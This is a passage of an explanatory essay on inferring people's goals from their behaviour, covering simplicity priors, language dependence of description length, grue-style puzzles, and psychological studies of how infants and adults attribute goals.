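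However, Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann that none of this makes short rules more likely to be true. Length is just a convenient way to order the rules, and any other whole-number quantity with a lowest value could be used instead. They also cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that a bias towards simplicity does no better than guessing when averaged over all possible true rules. Deep neural networks, which have such a bias, learn simple yes-or-no functions well but do no better than chance on average over all yes-or-no functions. Keinath-Esmail and Louis therefore think the more important question is why the data people care about are so simple.

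Suppose an algorithm searches for a planner and a goal in the same way, starting with the shortest pairs and stopping at the first that fits. If Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture is true, the algorithm will stop long before it reaches an acceptable pair, quite possibly at a degenerate one. Stopping early does little harm when the aim is prediction, because a rule that agrees with 1,455 random cases is probably right about most others. But a degenerate pair would correctly predict every future lunch and could still be completely wrong about what the man wants.

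### How much a change of language can matter

Every argument based on length also needs a language to measure length in. For Kolmogorov complexity, the standard reply is the *invariance theorem*. For any two general-purpose programming languages, there is a constant c such that

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c for every object x,

where K₁ and K₂ are the complexities in the two languages. The reason is that anyone can run a program from one language in the other by putting an interpreter in front of it, and the interpreter has a fixed length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes results of this kind as at least a partial answer to the charge that simplicity depends on language.

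The answer works for very long objects. If changing the language changes an object's complexity by at most c, and c is 1,000 bits, the change hardly affects a comparison between programs that differ by a million bits. But one object is certain to stay simpler than another only if their complexities differ by more than 2c, here 2,000 bits, because the change can add c to one and subtract c from the other. "She wants bread" and "she likes the walk" differ by far less, so there is no guarantee that the same one is simpler in both languages.

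Two observers who use different languages may begin with odds that differ by a factor of up to 2²ᶜ. If the hypotheses make different predictions, enough evidence will outweigh that factor, so someone who only wants to predict behaviour can wait for more data. But if two goals fit the behaviour equally well, the factor remains however much data the observers collect.

Two toy languages show how easily the order can reverse. Suppose a man always walks away from town along a road that runs between east and north-east. He may want to get as far east as possible or as far north-east as possible, and every step along the road serves both goals. The *compass language* has the letters e and n, for his distances east and north. The *diagonal language* has u, which means e + n, and v, which means e − n. Each language also has a plus sign and a full stop, so it has four symbols, and each symbol takes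 2 bits.

| Goal | Compass language | Diagonal language |
|---|---|---|
| As far east as possible | e. (4 bits) | u+v. (8 bits) |
| As far north-east as possible | e+n. (8 bits) | u. (4 bits) |

In the diagonal language, u + v equals 2e, which favours the same route as e because doubling a reward doesn't change which route is best. If each extra bit halves the prior, an observer who uses the compass language will favour east by 16 to one, and one who uses the diagonal language will favour north-east by 16 to one. When the man reaches open country and asks for directions, the first will send him east and the second north-east.

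### Grue emeralds and a taste for cruit

The diagonal letters may seem artificial to us because we define them using e and n, but the compass letters would seem just as artificial to someone who grew up with u and v and defined e as half of u + v. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this problem famous with the word *grue*. Something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue. "All emeralds are grue" is as short as "all emeralds are green", but it implies that the emeralds not examined by then are blue.

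The obvious objection to grue is that its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied by adding the word *bleen*, for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. A speaker who starts with grue and bleen has to mention the date to define green.

We can do the same at the canteen. Call a dish *cruit* if it is cake chosen at the counter or fruit ordered ahead, and *fruke* if it is fruit chosen at the counter or cake ordered ahead. In this language, the man who always takes cake at the counter and orders fruit ahead has one steady desire, for cruit, and no bias. A speaker who thinks he really wants fruit has to say that he wants cruit when he orders ahead and fruke at the counter. An observer who counts desires will therefore get an answer that depends on the vocabulary.

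The emerald case is easier because examining one new emerald after the date can refute the grue hypothesis. If the observer may explain the man's choice of lunch by adding a bias, no choice he makes can establish that he wants fruit instead of cruit.

Norton's solution is to use a language that suits the facts, one in which the truths are short. He gives the example of data that follow the straight line y = x. If someone records z instead of x, where x = sin z, the same data follow y = sin z, which no polynomial with a finite number of terms can match exactly. A person who tries straight lines first, then more complicated polynomials, will find the right curve immediately if they recorded x, but never if they recorded z. A new language can also make a scientific theory simpler. In 1920, the astronomer George Ellery Hale thought general relativity would always be beyond his grasp. By 1973,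 once physicists had a suitable mathematical language, a leading textbook was praising general relativity as the theory with the simplest geometric foundation.

Physicists could develop that language because they could test what they said in it. To find the right language for goals, an observer would already have to know some people's goals. The observer could use the words people use for their own wishes, but would then also adopt their judgements about which wishes count.

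Keinath-Esmail and Louis add that the best language for learning isn't always the one with the shortest formulas. The rule "a and b, or c and d" uses four letters. A learner can rewrite it as "a or c, and a or d, and b or c, and b or d", which uses eight. Finding a rule in the short form that fits the data is *NP-complete*, which means computer scientists don't expect any method to be fast on every large problem, but a fast algorithm exists for the longer form.

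### The form and the meaning of a goal

In the examples so far, changing the language affected the comparison between goals that would lead to different advice. A goal can also have many descriptions within a single language. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, distinguish a goal's form from its meaning. If the form is a reward function, for example, its meaning is how it ranks policies. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" have different forms and roughly the same meaning.

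Potential shaping changes a goal's form but not its meaning. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, also tries to beat the previous day's time. She must also dislike running slower than the day before, since otherwise her best plan would be to keep slowing down and improving again.

Shaping can make a goal's description much longer. In a town with 100 street corners, the reward "1 for reaching the bakery" takes a short program. If someone shapes this reward with an arbitrary 8-bit potential at each corner, the new reward function needs about 800 more bits but ranks the woman's routes in the same order. A prior that halves with each bit makes the shaped version about 2⁸⁰⁰ times less probable, although a friend who assumed either reward would give her the same advice in that town.

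A given language may be unable to express some meanings. Abel and Ho report a theorem that in some environments no reward function based only on the current state and action can separate a chosen set of good policies from the rest. Suppose the man chooses equally often in each situation and wants to be consistent, so that he would be happy with cake both at the counter and ahead, or with fruit both times, but not with a mixture. The totals for the two consistent policies add up to the sum of all four rewards, and so do the totals for the two mixtures, so the consistent policies can't both score higher than both mixtures. An observer who scores only such reward functions therefore can't consider the goal "be consistent", even though it takes only two words in English.

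An observer might therefore score a whole class of equivalent formulas instead of each formula. The observer could give the class the length of its shortest member, or add up the prior probabilities of all its members, as Bayes' rule requires for a prior over formulas. The two methods can disagree. Suppose one goal has only a single 10-bit formula, and another has only eight formulas of 12 bits each. The first goal is four times as probable if the observer uses the shortest formula, but the second is twice as probable if the observer adds up the probabilities, since 8 × 2⁻¹² = 2⁻⁹. Adding up probabilities can therefore make a goal more probable just because the language has many ways to write it.

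Scoring the class makes sense for a friend who advises the woman in the town where he has watched her, because it stops him from favouring one equivalent reward over another. It works less well if he wants to advise her somewhere new. Rewards that rank her policies identically at one level of patience can rank them differently at another, as the original and shaped rewards for the bakery did. He would then have to divide the class into smaller ones, whose members rank her policies identically in every situation where he might use them.

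The form of a goal may also matter if it describes how a person thinks. Abel and Ho suggest that "cook at home more" is easier to plan with than "eat out less", because it is easier to start from one dish than from all the restaurants to avoid. People with these two goals might therefore make different mistakes, and an observer who already had a model of how people plan could use those mistakes as some evidence about the form.

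The length of a class's shortest formula still depends on the language used. The walker's two observers would still disagree if they scored classes, because east and north-east differ in meaning. Scoring classes doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs either. A goal of zero and the reverse of the woman's real goal both rank her policies differently from her real goal, so each belongs to its own class, and both classes have short formulas.

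## Are human goals simple?

A prior that favours short goals works well only if, in whatever language the observer uses to describe goals, a person's true goal tends to be shorter than the wrong goals that fit the same behaviour. Nobody has a list of true goals to check this against, but psychologists have asked people to invent goals.

### Goals written as programs

In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) let people explore a simulation of a child's bedroom with balls, blocks and other objects, and asked each person to invent a one-player game with scoring rules. Of the 114 people who finished, some broke the instructions or described their game too vaguely, which left 98 games. The researchers translated these by hand into programs that take a record of what a player did and return a score.

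The programs are fairly small and have a lot in common. They contain 249 components (rules about play or about setting up the room), or about two and a half per game. Davidson and colleagues counted 126 different structures among these components, ignoring which objects the rules mention. The five most common structures account for 47.5 per cent of all uses, and 63 occur only once.

An efficient code can exploit this repetition. The most common structure, which describes an object moving while nobody holds it, accounts for 62 of roughly 525 uses, so it would take about 3 bits. A structure that occurs once would take about 9 bits, and the code would have to spell out any new structure. But Davidson and colleagues built their language around these games, extending it whenever a game contained something they couldn't yet express, and they left out two games as too complex to model. The games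 would probably have longer descriptions in a language chosen beforehand.

The researchers also studied what distinguishes human goals from other programs in the same language. They made 1,024 corrupted versions of each game by deleting a random part and growing a random replacement, then fitted a score, a weighted sum of 89 features, that ranked the real games above the corrupted ones. The largest weight went to how closely a game's sequences of symbols resembled those in the real games. Other large weights rewarded games whose rules described things players had done, and games that used everything they defined. The features included the size of each section, but the only kind of brevity that the ten largest weights rewarded was having little or no setup.

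Davidson and colleagues also drew programs at random from the grammar, choosing each rule as often as it appears in the real games. This resembles a simplicity prior, because every extra choice multiplies a program's probability by a number below one. The resulting programs got low scores, so knowing how often people use each rule was not enough to produce goals like theirs.

A search for high-scoring programs did better. It generated 2,000 games. Some were of the same kinds that people had invented, but most were of new kinds. A language model translated a sample of the human and generated programs back into English, and 100 new participants rated the games without knowing which ones people had invented. The table shows the average of their 892 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

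| Rating | Invented by people | Generated, same kinds | Generated, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

The differences between the first two columns were not statistically significant. Individual judges often disagreed, though, and even the real games averaged below 3 ("moderately human-like"). Games with higher fitted scores seemed more human-like and more fun, but less creative. A prior based on this score would therefore make unusual goals harder to infer. Davidson and colleagues mention Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space in a supermarket's car park. His goal can be stated in one line of English, but few people who saw him parking would have guessed it.

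The experiment also allowed a rare comparison between people's behaviour and the goals they had written down. Only 56 of the 98 inventors did everything their own game required, and 12 satisfied no part of it. The inventors had no financial reason to play well, and the software couldn't recognise a few of the rules. Still, someone who saw only their play would often have had little chance of working out the whole game.

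Games may also be simpler than most goals, since a player has to be able to explain a game in a few text boxes and finish it in one room. Davidson and colleagues accept that not all goals are games, and say it isn't obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program. Lasting values such as friendship or honesty seem at least as hard to write as programs.

### Short aims and long lists of concerns

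Armstrong and Mindermann cite writers from computer science, philosophy, neuroscience and economics who have argued that human values are complex, including Marvin Minsky, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The argument starts from the many things people care about, such as comfort, fairness, company, novelty and keeping their promises. Proposals to reduce these to one, such as pleasure, seem to leave something out, since most people would refuse a life of drugged contentment if it meant losing their friends. If none of these concerns follows from the others, a full description has to list each one and state how much of one a person would give up for another, which varies with the circumstances.

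Human goals would have a shorter description if they were roughly the same as evolution's, because natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. Armstrong and Mindermann reject that idea, and people who use contraception are an obvious counterexample. A better objection to the claim that human goals are complex is that a person's many tastes may come from a simple learning rule applied to a long and varied life. But to work out the tastes from that rule, an observer would also need a detailed record of the life, which would be far longer than the rule. Still, a long list of goals doesn't prove that they are complex, because it sets only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description.

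A person can have simple goals and complex values. Baker and colleagues distinguish general preferences, which apply across situations, from goals, which people form for a particular situation. For example, a woman's goal this evening may be to buy bread and get home. She also wants to avoid being run over, to leave her neighbours' flowers alone and to be in when her mother rings. Her walk shows almost none of these preferences, because nothing on the way requires her to change course to satisfy them.

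Abel and Ho give the example of someone who wants to run a marathon without getting injured. This runner still practises, but lengthens the runs gradually. An observer who followed the training for months might notice the concern about injury, while one who saw only the race probably would not.

A preference for short goals removes such concerns from the inferred goal. Suppose the woman has 20 of them, each takes 10 bits to state, and her usual walk is equally likely with or without them. If each bit halves the prior, the goal of just buying bread and getting home is 2²⁰⁰ times as probable as the goal that includes all 20 concerns. The odds against even a single concern are 1,024 to one. Watching her on more ordinary evenings wouldn't change these odds, so an observer could become certain that she doesn't care about anything her walk has never put at risk, and he would then recommend a short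 cut through somebody's garden if he found one.

He could avoid this by adding a symbol to his language that means "and the usual concerns". The full goal would then take only a few more bits to write than the bare one, and seeing her walk around a flower bed on one evening could be enough evidence to favour it. But the prior would work because he had put his knowledge of people into the language, and it would mislead him about anyone who lacked a usual concern or had an unusual one. The feature with the largest weight in Davidson and colleagues' model, resemblance to other people's goals, relies on the same kind of knowledge.

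### What infants expect

People start attributing goals before they can talk. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) describes experiments in which infants repeatedly watched a ball jump over an obstacle to reach another ball. After the researchers removed the obstacle, infants aged nine and 12 months looked longer when the ball made its old jump than when it took a new, straight path. Psychologists interpret longer looking as a sign that an event was unexpected. Infants who had first seen the ball jump when the obstacle wasn't in its way did not show this pattern.

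Gergely and Csibra explain such results by a principle of rational action, described in *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003). Infants assume that an action is meant to achieve some end by the most efficient means available. This assumption lets them work out a goal they never see achieved. In another experiment that Csibra describes, 12-month-olds saw a large ball follow a small one, detouring around a gap that was too narrow for it. When the researchers widened the gap, the infants looked longer if the large ball still took the detour, as if they had understood that it was trying to catch the small one.

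In *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, Liu and Spelke (2017) used curved paths to test whether infants simply expect things to move in straight lines. Twenty infants watched a ball with a face jump over several tall barriers. When it then met a very low barrier, they looked for an average of 16.24 seconds if it jumped as high as before and 11.35 seconds if it made a low jump. In a later experiment, other infants expected the low jump even from a ball that had previously jumped high for no reason. "Jump high" is a short goal that would explain that ball's past behaviour, but the infants apparently didn't attribute this goal to it. Their expectation seems to be more about how the agent plans than about how short its goal is.

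Infants also have expectations about which goals are likely. In *Minimal Cues of Possession Transfer Compel Infants to Ascribe the Goal of Giving*, a character pushes an object along a corridor to either a second character or a lifeless object. Infants tend to see the push as giving in the first case, but in the second it may look like a by-product of approaching the lifeless object. The movement is equally efficient in both cases, so efficiency alone doesn't explain the difference.

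Observers can infer someone's goal without knowing what that person cares about in general. *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* reports that infants who had seen an agent act efficiently towards an object expected the agent to keep pursuing it when new objects appeared, even though they had no information about how much the agent liked the new ones. The infants attributed a simple goal to the agent without assuming anything about its other preferences.

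The same habit would not help much at the canteen. Taking cake is an efficient way to get cake, and ordering fruit is an efficient way to get fruit, so an observer who reasoned like an infant would attribute a different goal at each lunch. Infants may not recognise failed or misguided pursuit of a goal. According to the review *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, inefficient behaviour may prevent infants between seven and 12 months from seeing a goal in an action.

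### How adults weigh costs and complexity

Older children and adults seem to assume that people choose the option with the greatest reward minus cost, an assumption called the *naive utility calculus*. Liu and Spelke cite evidence that children reason this way by age five. If the woman's detour adds five minutes to her trip, something about it must be worth at least that much time to her. This sets a minimum value for the reward but doesn't identify the reward.

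The cost can also contain much of the complexity. In Baker and colleagues' mazes, cost was just the distance travelled. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) found that when people act together, a model must also represent their relationship to explain how observers infer goals and costs. For example, someone may enjoy carrying a friend's shopping home but find it a chore to do the same for a stranger.

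Adults do resist attributing complicated goals to others when the evidence is weak. Baker and colleagues compare two people walking home from work. One makes small, irregular deviations, and we could invent an errand for each, but this person more likely just wants to get home. The other passes through the same place even when coming from a doctor's appointment, which suggests an intended stop.

In one experiment, 23 participants watched a character reach a target by one to four different paths. They then judged whether, from a new starting point, it would go directly to the target or through a possible intermediate stop. A model that allowed one such stop had a correlation of 0.96 with their judgements. The correlation was −0.03 for a model with a single fixed goal and 0.54 for one with changing goals, which had done best in the earlier maze experiment.

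In the best-fitting version, the prior probability that the character had an intermediate stop was 0.6, so complicated goals were not unlikely in general. Each particular stop was unlikely because there were many places it could be. Spreading the 0.6 evenly over the grid's 136 squares gives each stop a probability of about 0.0044, which makes having no stop about 91 times as probable as having any particular one. A wide range of other values fitted nearly as well, so the 0.6 is not a precise measurement of what the participants believed.

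Recent work has extended these experiments beyond mazes. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), participants saw someone make one move with building blocks and judged which of two finished structures the person intended. A planning model's predictions correlated strongly with their answers, but participants had only two goals to choose from. In the survey in *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), people had to supply their own explanations. Its instructions include a clip in which a blue box moves out of a corner and a red circle takes its place. The goal might be to put that circle in the corner, to put all red objects there, or to move everything to the top. The broadest of these goals is among the shortest to state, and it would lead to very different behaviour in a room with more objects.

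In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) measured how strongly people prefer simple explanations, meaning those with fewer causes. In simulated medical diagnoses, participants did not accept the more complex explanation unless the stated probabilities favoured it by a factor of four. Someone who relied on the probabilities alone would have accepted it as soon as it became more likely. Lombrozo concluded that people use simplicity to estimate prior probabilities when they lack clear information about them.

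A factor of four equals two bits. If people have a similar preference when they infer goals, it is much weaker than a prior based on length, because describing a second goal takes more than two bits in most languages. The preference also varies. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults compared a simple explanation with a complex one. They strongly preferred one cause to two when explaining two independent effects. The preference was modest when the two causes had to act together to produce a single effect, and it reversed under a third arrangement. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, point out that simple explanations usually have higher prior probability but often fit the data less well. For example, in the case of the smoker who wishes to quit, "they want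 to smoke" does not explain the clinic appointments, and most observers would accept a second desire to account for them.

### What agreement between observers proves

Participants in these experiments tended to reach similar conclusions. That fits Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that people share normative assumptions, but people can share a false assumption. Baker and colleagues correlated their models with observers' judgements, so the correlations would have been just as high if all the observers had been wrong in the same way.

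There is some reason to trust the shared assumptions. People plan in similar ways, so an observer who uses their own mind as a model will often be right about someone else. People also correct each other, so someone who passes a friend the salt when the friend was reaching for the pepper soon finds out. Such correction works well for immediate aims but less well for longer-term ones. For example, the man at the canteen may thank whoever hands him the cake and regret eating it an hour later.

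A shared expectation can also distort what people see. In *Cues to intention bias action perception toward the most efficient trajectory*, adults watched a hand reach for something and suddenly disappear, then touched the screen where they had last seen it. Their answers were biased towards the most efficient path. Many observers could therefore agree about where the hand had been and all be mistaken. The researchers could detect the error because they knew the hand's position, but nobody has an independent record of what the man at the canteen wants.

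People in different cultures also explain behaviour differently. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a contrast between American and Indian explanations from a 1984 study by Joan Miller. She attributed it to cultural ideas of what a person is, not to differences in knowledge or experience. If she was right, giving both groups more information about the behaviour would not have made their explanations agree.

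Much of the evidence for agreement comes from narrow groups. Liu and Spelke recruited infants around Boston, and Baker and colleagues recruited adults through the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Expectations about how to get past a wall may well be the same elsewhere, since walls block everyone, but judgements about temptation seem more likely to differ. Suppose people in one community think that taking cake at the counter is weakness, while people in another think that ordering fruit in advance is a way of impressing colleagues. Observers within each community would agree about what the man wants, but the two communities would give opposite answers. A canteen serving both could not use agreement to choose between the two answers.
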